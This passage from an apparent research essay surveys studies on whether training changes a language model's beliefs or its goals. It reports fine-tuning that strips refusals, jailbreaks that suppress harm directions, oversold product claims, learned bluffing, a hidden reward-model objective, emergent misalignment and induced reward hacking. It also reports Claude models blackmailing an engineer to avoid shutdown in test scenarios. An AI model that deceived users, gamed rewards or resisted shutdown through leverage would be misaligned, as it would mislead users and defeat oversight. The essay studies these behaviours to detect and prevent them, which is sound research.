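Some experiments come close to such a test. Researchers train a model to behave differently, then check whether it still holds the belief that went with its old behaviour. The clearest results come from models that stopped refusing harmful requests and from shopping assistants that began to oversell.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

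Chat models usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Researchers had found a direction in the activations that controls such refusals, and often assumed that it also represented the model's judgement of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two. Chat software usually adds a few fixed markers after the user's last word to close the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues deleted these markers, models refused harmful requests much less often, so refusal seemed to arise after the model had read the request.

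They therefore recorded activations at the end of the request and again at the last marker. At each position they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared the model's mistakes with these clusters. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last marker this reversed, and the requests grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them.

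Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misjudged how harmful those requests were, which would also explain the grouping at the last marker. To investigate, they steered models with a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the request and a refusal direction computed at the last marker. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. A refusal alone therefore wasn't enough to tell what each direction represented.

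Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with their *reply inversion* test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful then has to give an agreeable answer, whereas a push towards refusal makes "No" more likely.

| The user wants to | No steering | Steering that reverses the harm judgement | Refusal direction added |
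|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

The refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" on both requests, whatever "No" means in context, so a researcher who tried it only on the bomb request might wrongly conclude that it had changed the model's judgement about bombs. The harmfulness direction changes the answer in the way a changed judgement would. It affects both the model's refusals and its answers to questions about harm, so it partly meets the reuse criterion for a belief.

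A model can also still represent a request as harmful when the prompt tries to persuade it not to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by which cluster the model's internal state falls in at the end of the request. The detector was right 75% of the time on prompts that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

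### Teaching a model to accept harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and report that this had little effect on the models' internal judgement of harm. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar pattern in three code-writing models. They fine-tuned each on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then fitted probes to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, with separate probes for the original and fine-tuned versions.

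The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. In the later layers, it stayed above 0.97 in all three models, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a cybersecurity test rose from 8–31% to 97–98%.

Tian and colleagues caution that fitting a new probe to each version shows only that the information is still available, not that the fine-tuned model uses it as before. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in wording, so a probe might separate them even if the model made no judgement about harm. Where researchers take the reading can cause a related problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last piece of text in the request explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs.

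A probe fitted before the update and left unchanged gives stronger evidence, because it works only if the old direction still separates the requests. But it can also falsely indicate a change in belief. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes training models against a fixed harmfulness probe. The training shifted the models' activations across the probe's boundary, but their answers stayed largely harmful, and a new linear probe could still have separated harmful from harmless. A developer should therefore use both a fixed probe and a new one, then run the reply inversion test on both versions of the model. If steering along the original harmfulness direction still changes the updated model's verdicts, the model still uses that direction to judge harm.

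The exploratory study *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* suggests that the representation of harm starts to form before the model learns to refuse. Directions taken from late in the first stage of training had modest effects on the finished chat model, while those from later stages had much larger effects. Chat training may therefore have strengthened the connection between an existing representation and refusal, and harmful fine-tuning may then have weakened that connection.

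### Was refusal a goal or a habit?

Some of Tian and colleagues' other results suggest that much of what changed in the fine-tuned models was a habit. So even if the models still recognise harm, their changed behaviour doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped caring about it. After fine-tuning one model on harmful code, the researchers found 32 requests for which it was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. For 22 of them, it started to refuse and then produced the harmful content anyway. A model that refused in order to prevent harm would have little reason to do this.

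The fine-tuned models also began refusing harmless requests. Across five models, refusals on a test of safe prompts rose from an average of about 4% to 59%, while attacks succeeded about 95% of the time on three tests of harmful coding requests. Neither indifference to harm nor a new aim of complying with everything would predict this. The training seems to have disrupted the conditions under which the models refuse. (It may also have changed their judgement of the safe prompts, which the probes for cybersecurity requests didn't cover.)

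Training on harmful requests from general subjects weakened one model's refusals of harmful coding requests more than training on harmful code did. A refusal mechanism shared across subjects would explain this. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions varied less across categories of risk than harmfulness directions did, so damage to refusal in one subject could easily spread to others.

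To defend models during harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues also trained them to give the same refusal to eight fixed harmful prompts, and kept their first-word probabilities on those prompts close to the original models'. This lowered average attack success from 95% to 23%. When they trained only the first word of the refusal, attack success was about 62%. Evidently the models had to learn to continue a refusal as well as start one, as we would expect of a learned sequence of words.

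In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" in the reply inversion test isn't really refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words associated with refusal. They left open whether models represent the more general idea of declining to answer.

Chua and Wu treat the gap between recognising harm and refusing as a fault to repair. Chua and Wu (2026), in *HARC*, found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction, so some attacks do seem to change the model's judgement. Even then, the model recognised the content as harmful while writing it. As Microsoft's *HARC* model card explains, the training objective has three parts:

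- A penalty that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, in both the prompt and the reply.
- A penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.
- Ordinary training on the text of refusals to harmful requests.

Chua and Wu report that their method balanced safety, capability and usability better than six other methods. But if the coupling now makes the two directions rise and fall together, they will be less useful to a developer trying to tell whether a later update changed the model's judgement of harm or only its tendency to refuse.

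### Overselling without false beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested assistants much like the one in the blender example. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They compared Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. In 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios, a customer wanted a particular feature. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each, in which the assistant's private information indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or might or might not have it. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. For Llama-3-8B, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature this often:

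| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to the first token of each answer. These estimates changed far less than the assistant's claims. The researchers conclude that the assistant had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

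This measure of belief uses the model's output, not its activations, so it can't rule out that the assistant answers quizzes and customers from different internal states. Still, the assistant didn't repeat its sales claims on the quiz, so if it has acquired a goal of making sales, it apparently doesn't pursue that goal by giving false answers there.

Their *Bullshit Index* measures how weakly a model's claims depend on its beliefs:

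BI = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average degree of belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all its degrees of belief, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The result, r, is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs or, like a consistent liar's, reverse them. An index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

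Suppose the assistant assigns four blenders probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of being able to crush ice. If it tells customers that only the first two can, r is about 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says that only the first and last can, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it says that the first three can, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.27, but the assistant hasn't become indifferent to the truth in any ordinary sense. It still makes the claim only when the probability it assigns is high enough, but it has lowered the threshold from around 0.5 to around 0.2.

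The rates in the table suggest that a lower threshold explains much of the change. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, which relates the log-odds of an answer to the log-odds of a belief, indifference would reduce β and a greater readiness to make the claim would raise α. On the log-odds scale, training raised the three rates by 1.8 to 3.0, while the gap between products with and without the feature shrank only from about 4.0 to 3.0. The calculation is rough because the table gives the assistant's information rather than its degree of belief, and because one rate is close to 100%. It suggests, though, that the trained assistant still responds to the facts but needs much less evidence to make a positive claim.

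Liang and colleagues also used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the association between the assistant's information and its claims. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. This isn't conclusive, because Cramér's V can also fall when an assistant becomes more likely to make positive claims in every situation.

A lower threshold could come from a changed goal, such as caring more about pleasing the customer now and less about a complaint later. It could also come from a habit of writing upbeat sentences, or from a changed belief that the quiz didn't cover, such as what the people rating the assistant want to hear. To distinguish these, a researcher could tell the assistant that customers will rate it only after using the product for a month. An assistant that aims at satisfaction or a good rating should then make fewer false claims, while one acting from habit should make as many as before.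 To separate satisfaction from ratings, the researcher could say that the raters reward positive claims even when customers end up unhappy.

### Agreement that may be honest

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, may be another case of changed conduct with unchanged belief, but a model may also agree with a false statement because it doesn't know the statement is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore builds its sycophancy tests only from facts that a model judges correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only questions that the model answers correctly even when the options are swapped, then counts how many answers change after a user states a wrong opinion.

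A model may know the answer at first and then change its belief during the conversation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers record a model's answer to a science or mathematics question, then ask again as a user who claims relevant expertise and prefers a different answer. They count a switch to the user's answer as "sycophantic lying". But an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that was unsure may reasonably change its mind. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) studies how conformity depends on the model's uncertainty.

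A researcher could use a truth probe before and after the customer's remark to help tell whether the assistant was persuaded or only being agreeable. If the assistant agrees that a blender can crush ice but the probe's score for that claim stays low, it is probably going along with the customer. If the score rises, the customer may have persuaded it. The researcher could then ask the assistant to write a private stock note about the blender in the same conversation. A persuaded assistant should repeat the claim there, while an agreeable one has less reason to.

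### Learning to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a probe fitted before training to study a model that learned to bluff. They gave a small Qwen model logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a goal statement. The model had to say whether the goal followed and justify its answer. They deliberately gave it a reward of b for claiming that the goal followed, even without a valid proof. It received r for saying that the goal didn't follow, but only if a checker accepted its justification.

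When the goal doesn't follow, a bluff always earns b. An honest answer earns r only if the model's justification succeeds, which happens with probability p, so it earns p·r on average. The model started with p = 0.77 on the easier puzzles, so with b = r = 1, honesty would earn 0.77 on average and bluffing would earn 1. Across these puzzles, two code models and a mathematics task, no run with p·r/b above 1 ended with a collapse in honesty. When the ratio was well below 1, the models learned to bluff. On the easier puzzles, the original probe could still read the right answer from a model whose honesty had collapsed.

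Bottman and Oblomkov's probe still worked without refitting, which avoids the main weakness of refitted probes. They cite work by Nabi (2026) in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction while a refitted probe stayed accurate. However, they read their own probe at only one position in the text and tested it on one small model.

Their explanation of the bluffing doesn't require the model to have a goal, because the training algorithm reinforces any answer that gets more reward than the average for the same puzzle. A reward-seeking model would also learn to bluff, so distinguishing it from a model that bluffs out of habit would again require changing what the model believes about the reward.

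### When the internals change and conduct doesn't

Preference training can also alter a model's internals with little effect on its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six training algorithms on three small models. For each version, they fitted probes to distinguish answers that raters preferred from those they rejected. Two algorithms, KTO and GRPO, made the answers easier to distinguish. Direct preference optimisation and ORPO made them harder to distinguish in two of the three models. The other two had little effect.

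KTO and direct preference optimisation had opposite effects on the probes, but this was not apparent from Qwen3-4B's overall scores on a conversation benchmark. The model scored 7.35 before either method, 7.28 after KTO and 7.39 after direct preference optimisation. Models with similar overall scores can still behave differently.

The probes don't establish that the model's own preferences changed. Raters tend to prefer accurate, well-written answers, so a probe may detect quality, what the model believes raters like, or what the model itself favours. *MENTIS* (2026) calls for similar caution. It compares models before and after preference training and calls the differences "belief change", but it defines this as a change in how internal directions are organised and explicitly does not claim that the model has revised a belief.

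### What a stable belief leaves open

Suppose the updated assistant now recommends the blender, but the developer finds that it still gives the blender a 0.4 probability of being reliable. The probe's score and the warranty estimate haven't changed. This rules out a new belief that the blender is reliable, but the cause could still be a goal, a habit or a different belief, for example that the shop wants this blender promoted or that the assistant's job is to act as a salesperson.

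The refusal experiments have the same gap. A model fine-tuned on compliant answers may still recognise a request as harmful but now believe that its users are security professionals with permission. Researchers would need to measure its beliefs about users and permission as well as harm. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks on a real company depended partly on a belief of this kind.

A judgement of harm may also be partly evaluative, because calling an action "harmful" usually condemns it as well as describing what it is likely to do. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe gave harmful exchanges lower scores than harmless ones for the default assistant, so a harmfulness direction could overlap with a preference. If it does, fine-tuning may have preserved the model's negative evaluation of harmful requests but weakened that evaluation's influence on its behaviour. In that case, "unchanged knowledge and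 a new goal" would misdescribe both what stayed the same and what changed.

A researcher could test this by giving the model an evil persona, which reversed the preference probe's scores on Gemma. If the bomb request still scores as harmful along the harmfulness direction while its preference score reverses, the direction mainly describes the request. If both scores reverse, the direction probably includes an evaluation of the request. The researcher could also steer along the harmfulness direction and ask the model how many people a described accident would injure. If the estimate changes, that would be evidence that the direction affects the model's factual beliefs about harm.

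To find out whether the fine-tuned model has lost a goal or only a habit of refusing, the researcher needs a task in which the model could cause harm that nobody has requested. For example, the model might have to free up disk space by one of two equally quick methods, one of which would delete another customer's records. Before the model chooses, the researcher checks that it knows what each method would do.

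| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safe method | Chooses the safe method | Lost a habit of refusing and kept the aim of avoiding this harm |
| Chooses the safe method | Chooses either method about equally often | Lost the aim of avoiding this harm |
| Chooses the safe method | Prefers the destructive method | May have acquired a harmful aim |
| Chooses either method about equally often | Chooses either method about equally often | Probably never had the aim in this setting |

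The researcher should vary the task, because a model could also have a habit of choosing commands that look safe. If the fine-tuned model prefers the destructive method, blocking that method would help show whether it has a goal or a habit, as with the useless key.

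## Training in which beliefs and goals moved together

In the refusal and overselling experiments, the models' knowledge changed little, so researchers could look elsewhere for the change. Training that changes both a model's beliefs and its goals is harder to diagnose, because researchers can't assume that one stayed the same when they measure the other.

### A hidden objective built in two stages

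In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge and an aim in separate stages. They first trained it on documents about 52 supposed reward-model biases, and then to secretly exploit 47 of them. Afterward, they challenged other researchers to discover what they had done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested natural language autoencoders on a model trained in the same two stages.

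The five biases left out of the second stage help separate knowledge, habit and aim.

| What the model acquired | The 47 biases it learned to exploit | The 5 biases it only read about |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the biases alone | Doesn't exploit them | Doesn't exploit them |
| A separate habit for each trained behaviour | Exploits them | Doesn't exploit them |
| Knowledge, and an aim of pleasing reward models | Exploits them | Exploits them |

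The model exploited biases from both groups. Separate habits can't explain this, because nobody had trained it to exploit the last five. It had to use information from the documents, and the second stage seems to have given it a reason to act on that information. This argument assumes that the model wasn't already exploiting those five biases after the first stage, which isn't always safe to assume because training on documents alone can change a model's behavior.

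Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send it prompts, and failed. The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searches of the training data. With an autoencoder, an investigator can take an odd answer, such as chocolate in a savoury recipe, and look up which features were active while the model wrote it. If one of those features responds to text about reward-model bias, the investigator can search the training data for that topic.

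Like the natural language autoencoders' explanations, such a feature is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but not that it has the goal. In the audit, the best evidence for the goal was that the model exploited biases it had only read about. The training data also showed where the knowledge and the behavior had each come from, so a developer who keeps records of every training stage has evidence that probes don't provide.

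### Narrow training, broad malice

Marks and colleagues chose what each stage should teach, but in *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad answer changes a model's behavior much more broadly, in ways that aren't in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

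In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

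To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues took four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for text like that used in its first stage of training.
2. Measure how much each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 features with large increases.
3. Steer the original model towards each feature to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the fine-tuned models away from it to see whether they recover.
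4. Interpret the features with the largest effects by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the other top ten respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. It also gave an early warning, becoming noticeable when only 5% of the training data was bad, although models trained on that mixture still scored zero on the misalignment test.

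Steering towards the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods. Steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors, but people who speak sarcastically say things they know are untrue, so neither result suggests that the model had acquired false beliefs.

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice contained no information about code, so it can't have corrected a false belief about which code is safe. It may have restored the assistant's usual character or its idea of what kind of answer people want. Even after longer training on health advice, the model was more likely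 to write insecure code than it was after training on secure code, so the broad malice and the original bad coding were partly separate.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters using nine very small adapters. Six adapters contributed to general misalignment, and two specialised in misconduct within the subject of the training data. Removing a direction taken from one misaligned model also suppressed misaligned answers in others, even those fine-tuned on different data.

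A shared direction makes it less likely that each model acquired its own set of false beliefs, because false beliefs about medicine and about sport would differ. However, Soligo and colleagues found the direction by contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones, so it could combine an intention to harm with a hostile tone or a low opinion of users. A direction built from blender recommendations would similarly combine a belief with an aim.

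### Does the model believe the bad advice?

A model that tells a user to ignore chest pain may have come to believe that chest pain is harmless, or it may still believe that chest pain can be dangerous. Two studies come close to determining which is true, but neither tested what such a model believes about medicine.

In the first, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied truth probes to models trained on bad medical advice and to models trained to play historical figures such as Darwin. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. They also had the models assert false claims, then challenged them and asked questions that depended on the claims. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

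| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defended false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The false claims for the historical figures were ones that people of the time believed. The medical-advice model's truth score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, and its other two columns cover 13 kinds of statement, none of them about medicine. The results therefore give only an indirect answer, which is that training on bad medical advice changed how the model represented claims about history.

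This looks like more than acting. When challenged, the role-playing models usually gave up their characters' false claims, while the medical-advice model often defended its claims. But it also defended falsehoods about plain facts, such as which city is the capital of France, even though the truth scores of those claims barely changed. Its high rate of defence may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to defend its answers rather than belief in them. A claim that a dictator was a visionary leader expresses approval as well as stating a falsehood, so its truth score could rise because the model's values had changed. Changed values are a weaker explanation for outright denials of historical facts, whose scores rose the most.

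Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code, which contains no medical claims. Scores for historical denial rose again, by 0.23 in a smaller Qwen model, although only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned. A model's view of history can evidently shift without training on false medical claims.

The second study measured whether models believe the wrong answers they learn to give. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. When the trained models chose between written options, they still gave the true answers higher probability. But as the trained answers grew more wrong, truth probes became less able to distinguish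 them from truths, so the two measures support different conclusions about how much the models' beliefs had changed.

They then taught the model one false version of a recent news event at a time. For each of 12 events, they generated two sets of answers. In one, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a coherent world in which it was true. They deleted these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. Afterwards they used a truth probe to calculate how much belief in the true version survived:

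surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

If the averages are 1.5 and 0.3 and the spread is 0.4, the surviving belief is 3. A value of zero or less means the model no longer represents the true version as more likely.

Every model asserted the falsehood it had learned, but models that retained more belief in the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For the first kind of training data, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent stories caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Safety filters flagged almost none of the data, and directions that represent character traits such as dishonesty didn't predict which version would cause more misalignment.

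An attempt to change a belief can therefore fail and change the model's conduct instead. Suppose the blender assistant has read many records of burnt-out motors, and the update trains it to tell customers that the blender is reliable. If the assistant comes to believe this, the damage may be limited to blenders. If it doesn't, the update has trained it to say something it represents as false, and it may become less honest about other things. The evidence for this is still correlational. The two kinds of training data also differed in style, and the coherent stories did less harm even when the original belief survived to the same degree, so belief can't be the only cause.

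However, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. If disbelief drives misalignment, the obviously wrong advice should have caused more. Some of its effect may have been hidden, because models trained on it often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grader classed as incoherent.

The medical-advice models' reports about themselves also provide some evidence. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) had such a model read descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and it almost always picked the misaligned one as more like itself. When it had to choose between one of its own harmful answers and a substitute, it picked its own 88% of the time. This fits a model that knows its advice is bad. But when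 asked to rate its harmful answers, it underestimated how harmful they were, which would fit a model that partly believes them. All the models tested made similar errors, and they also rated harmless answers as more harmful than they were, so the low ratings may only reflect a tendency to guess near the middle.

A direct test would be to ask the medical-advice model to estimate how many of 1,000 patients who followed its advice would end up in hospital, and to probe medical statements that weren't in its training data. If the model expects many of the patients to be harmed and still recommends the treatment, it is knowingly giving bad advice.

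### Documents that change conduct

Training on documents can change a model's behavior even when the documents don't demonstrate that behavior. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set describes Claude as hacking whenever it can, and the other describes it as never hacking. Neither set contains an example of hacking.

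The researchers trained several models on each set and gave them tasks with a temptation to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. They also checked how often the models' private reasoning mentioned maximising reward.

| | No documents | Claude hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: hacked | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model: reasoned about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
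| Claude Haiku: hacked | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku: reasoned about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The results were less consistent in other models. One didn't hack more after the first set of documents, and another didn't hack less after the second.

Each set of documents makes claims about how to earn reward as well as about Claude's character. The first set says that hacking is the most efficient way, and the second says that doing what the user intended is. A model that already cared a little about reward would hack more after the first set and less after the second, even if it ignored everything about Claude's character. So a change in hacking need not mean that the models formed a belief about Claude from the documents and then acted as they believed Claude would.

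After training on the second set of documents, the largest model reasoned about reward more often than before but hacked less. We would expect this from a model that had started to seek reward but believed that honest work earned the most. To separate the two influences, researchers could write two new sets of documents. In one, Claude would seek reward in a world where honest work earns the most. In the other, it would be indifferent to reward in a world where hacking earns the most. If the model hacks more only after the set in which hacking earns the most, it is responding to what it has learned about earning reward. If it hacks more only after the set in which Claude seeks reward, it is copying the character.

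More realistic assistant training later removed most of the extra deception and all measurable tampering with tests, though smaller differences in sycophancy sometimes remained. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, after which the models reasoned little about reward. They then trained them in an environment that rewarded hacking. Hacking increased in all the models, but those that had read about a reward-hacking Claude mentioned reward much more often in their reasoning, a difference that counting hacks alone would have missed.

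In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

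The researchers suspect that the original model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often would. In a related test, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This suggests that its good behavior depended partly on playing the Claude character, and that it drew on other ideas of what AIs are like when playing a different one.

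Training on examples of good conduct worked better when the examples included reasons. Training on roughly 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant resisted a temptation reduced average misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. Training on it produced the same improvement as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

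Kutasov and colleagues published examples of a model's reasoning before and after training on this advice. In both versions, the model writes that an engineer's affair gives it leverage and that a shutdown would end its work. Before training, it concludes that its assigned goal justifies blackmail, whereas after training it calls blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepts the shutdown. The facts it mentions are much the same, so the training seems to have changed what the model treats as a good reason to act. That could be a change in its moral judgement, its goal or both, and the written reasoning may not reveal what determined the choice.

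Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found, for example, that training on scenarios close to the blackmail test made models behave well on it but improved their behaviour much less elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the test might have concluded that the models had given up a harmful goal, when they had learned how to behave in one kind of situation.

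Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of their *model spec*, a document that sets out how they should behave. Marks and colleagues also taught the relevant knowledge first when they created a hidden objective. Kutasov and colleagues note the resemblance, and say that once documents have described a whole character, training on a few of its traits can bring out the rest.

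### A new belief, a new goal or a different persona

These results have three main explanations. The model may have acquired a new belief about what the assistant is like and be acting on it. It may have acquired a new goal, such as harming users. Or training may have made a different persona the default, with its own beliefs and goals. The *persona selection model*, a 2026 proposal by Samuel Marks and colleagues, gives the third explanation. On this view, when the training data shows an assistant giving dangerous advice, the network treats this as evidence that the assistant is a malicious or sarcastic character, and then writes as that character on other subjects too.

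| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| New belief about the assistant | The model's description of itself matches its conduct | Matched after three kinds of training and failed after three others |
| New goal of causing harm | The model pursues harm consistently and finds another route when researchers block one | Harmful answers were inconsistent, and none of these studies blocked a route |
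| Different persona | Traits of a familiar kind of character change together, and good examples on one subject improve conduct on others | Both happened, but self-descriptions didn't always change |

Weckauff and colleagues tested the first prediction on six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the description of a misaligned AI in 96 to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the description of an aligned AI every time. But in ten attempts at each question, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the legal-advice model to 92% and the security-advice model to 97%. The insecure-code model picked its harmful answers as its own only 14% of the time.

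A malicious character might lie about being malicious, so these reports don't prove that the three models believe they are good. Still, anyone who explains emergent misalignment by a belief about the assistant has to say why half the models don't report that belief. A related problem is that models trained on the documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A belief about Claude needs some further step before it changes what a model does, such as the model seeing itself as Claude or wanting to be like Claude.

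The goal explanation has the least direct support. When Weckauff and colleagues sampled ten answers per question instead of one, many more questions got at least one harmful answer, so the models were harmful on some attempts and not on others. A model that was consistently trying to harm users should do so more reliably, unless it was also trying to avoid detection. To test for a goal, researchers could give the model a task in which the obvious way to cause harm is unavailable but a less obvious one remains, as with the blocked path to the useless key.

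The persona explanation has passed more tests than the other two. It predicts that features for villains and sarcastic speakers will become more active, that training on medical advice will affect claims about history, and that training on correct health advice will improve a model trained on insecure code. But researchers can adjust the persona to fit almost any result, for example by supposing that the insecure-code model plays a villain who poses as a good assistant. The explanation would be more informative if researchers used the features active after training to predict how a model will describe itself before asking it.

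If the persona explanation is right, training would have replaced a whole set of beliefs and goals rather than just one, and each would need its own test while the model is playing the new character. Undoing the changes would also take more than one repair. If the blender update made the shop's assistant generally dishonest, training it on a few hundred honest answers about other products might restore its general honesty without changing its claims about the blender. Similarly, training GPT-4o on correct health advice removed most of its malice, but it still wrote some insecure code.

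## Changing a belief on purpose to reveal a goal

Convincing the shop's assistant that its grader now prefers a rival blender would help show whether its goal is to win the grader's approval. This kind of test lets a researcher learn about a goal without first finding it inside the model. The researcher changes one belief, tries to leave the goal as it was, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match the new belief. Psychologists have long used the same reasoning to study rats and people.

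### What a rat knows and what it wants

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains the view of the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of the result. The knowledge is close to a belief and the value is close to a desire, and there is a test for each.

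*Contingency degradation* changes whether the action still works. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and then pellets start to arrive whether or not it presses. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of the link between an action and its outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

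If pressing brings a pellet 40% of the time and not pressing never does, ΔP is 0.4. If pellets then become just as likely without a press, ΔP falls to 0. A rat that presses because it expects pressing to bring a pellet should then press less.

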